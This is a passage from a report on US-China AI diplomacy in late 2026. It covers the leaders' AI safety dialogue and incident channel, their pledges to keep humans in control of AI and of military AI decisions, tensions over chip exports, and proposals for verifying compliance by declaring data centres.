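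At that meeting, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but China's statement still called the technology AI.

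Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

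Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the other could check this, and counting chips would not help because it cannot show who made a decision.

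Chips remained a source of conflict. Washington had announced its rule on foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He did not mention inspections in return.

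Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their dialogue resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, which focus on transparency and building confidence. It is still far from mutual verification, because neither side has publicly offered to declare its chips or open a data centre to inspection. Barnett suggests that the two governments start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. This would reveal little about the largest sites, which satellites can already see, but it would give each government a declaration to check against its own intelligence.
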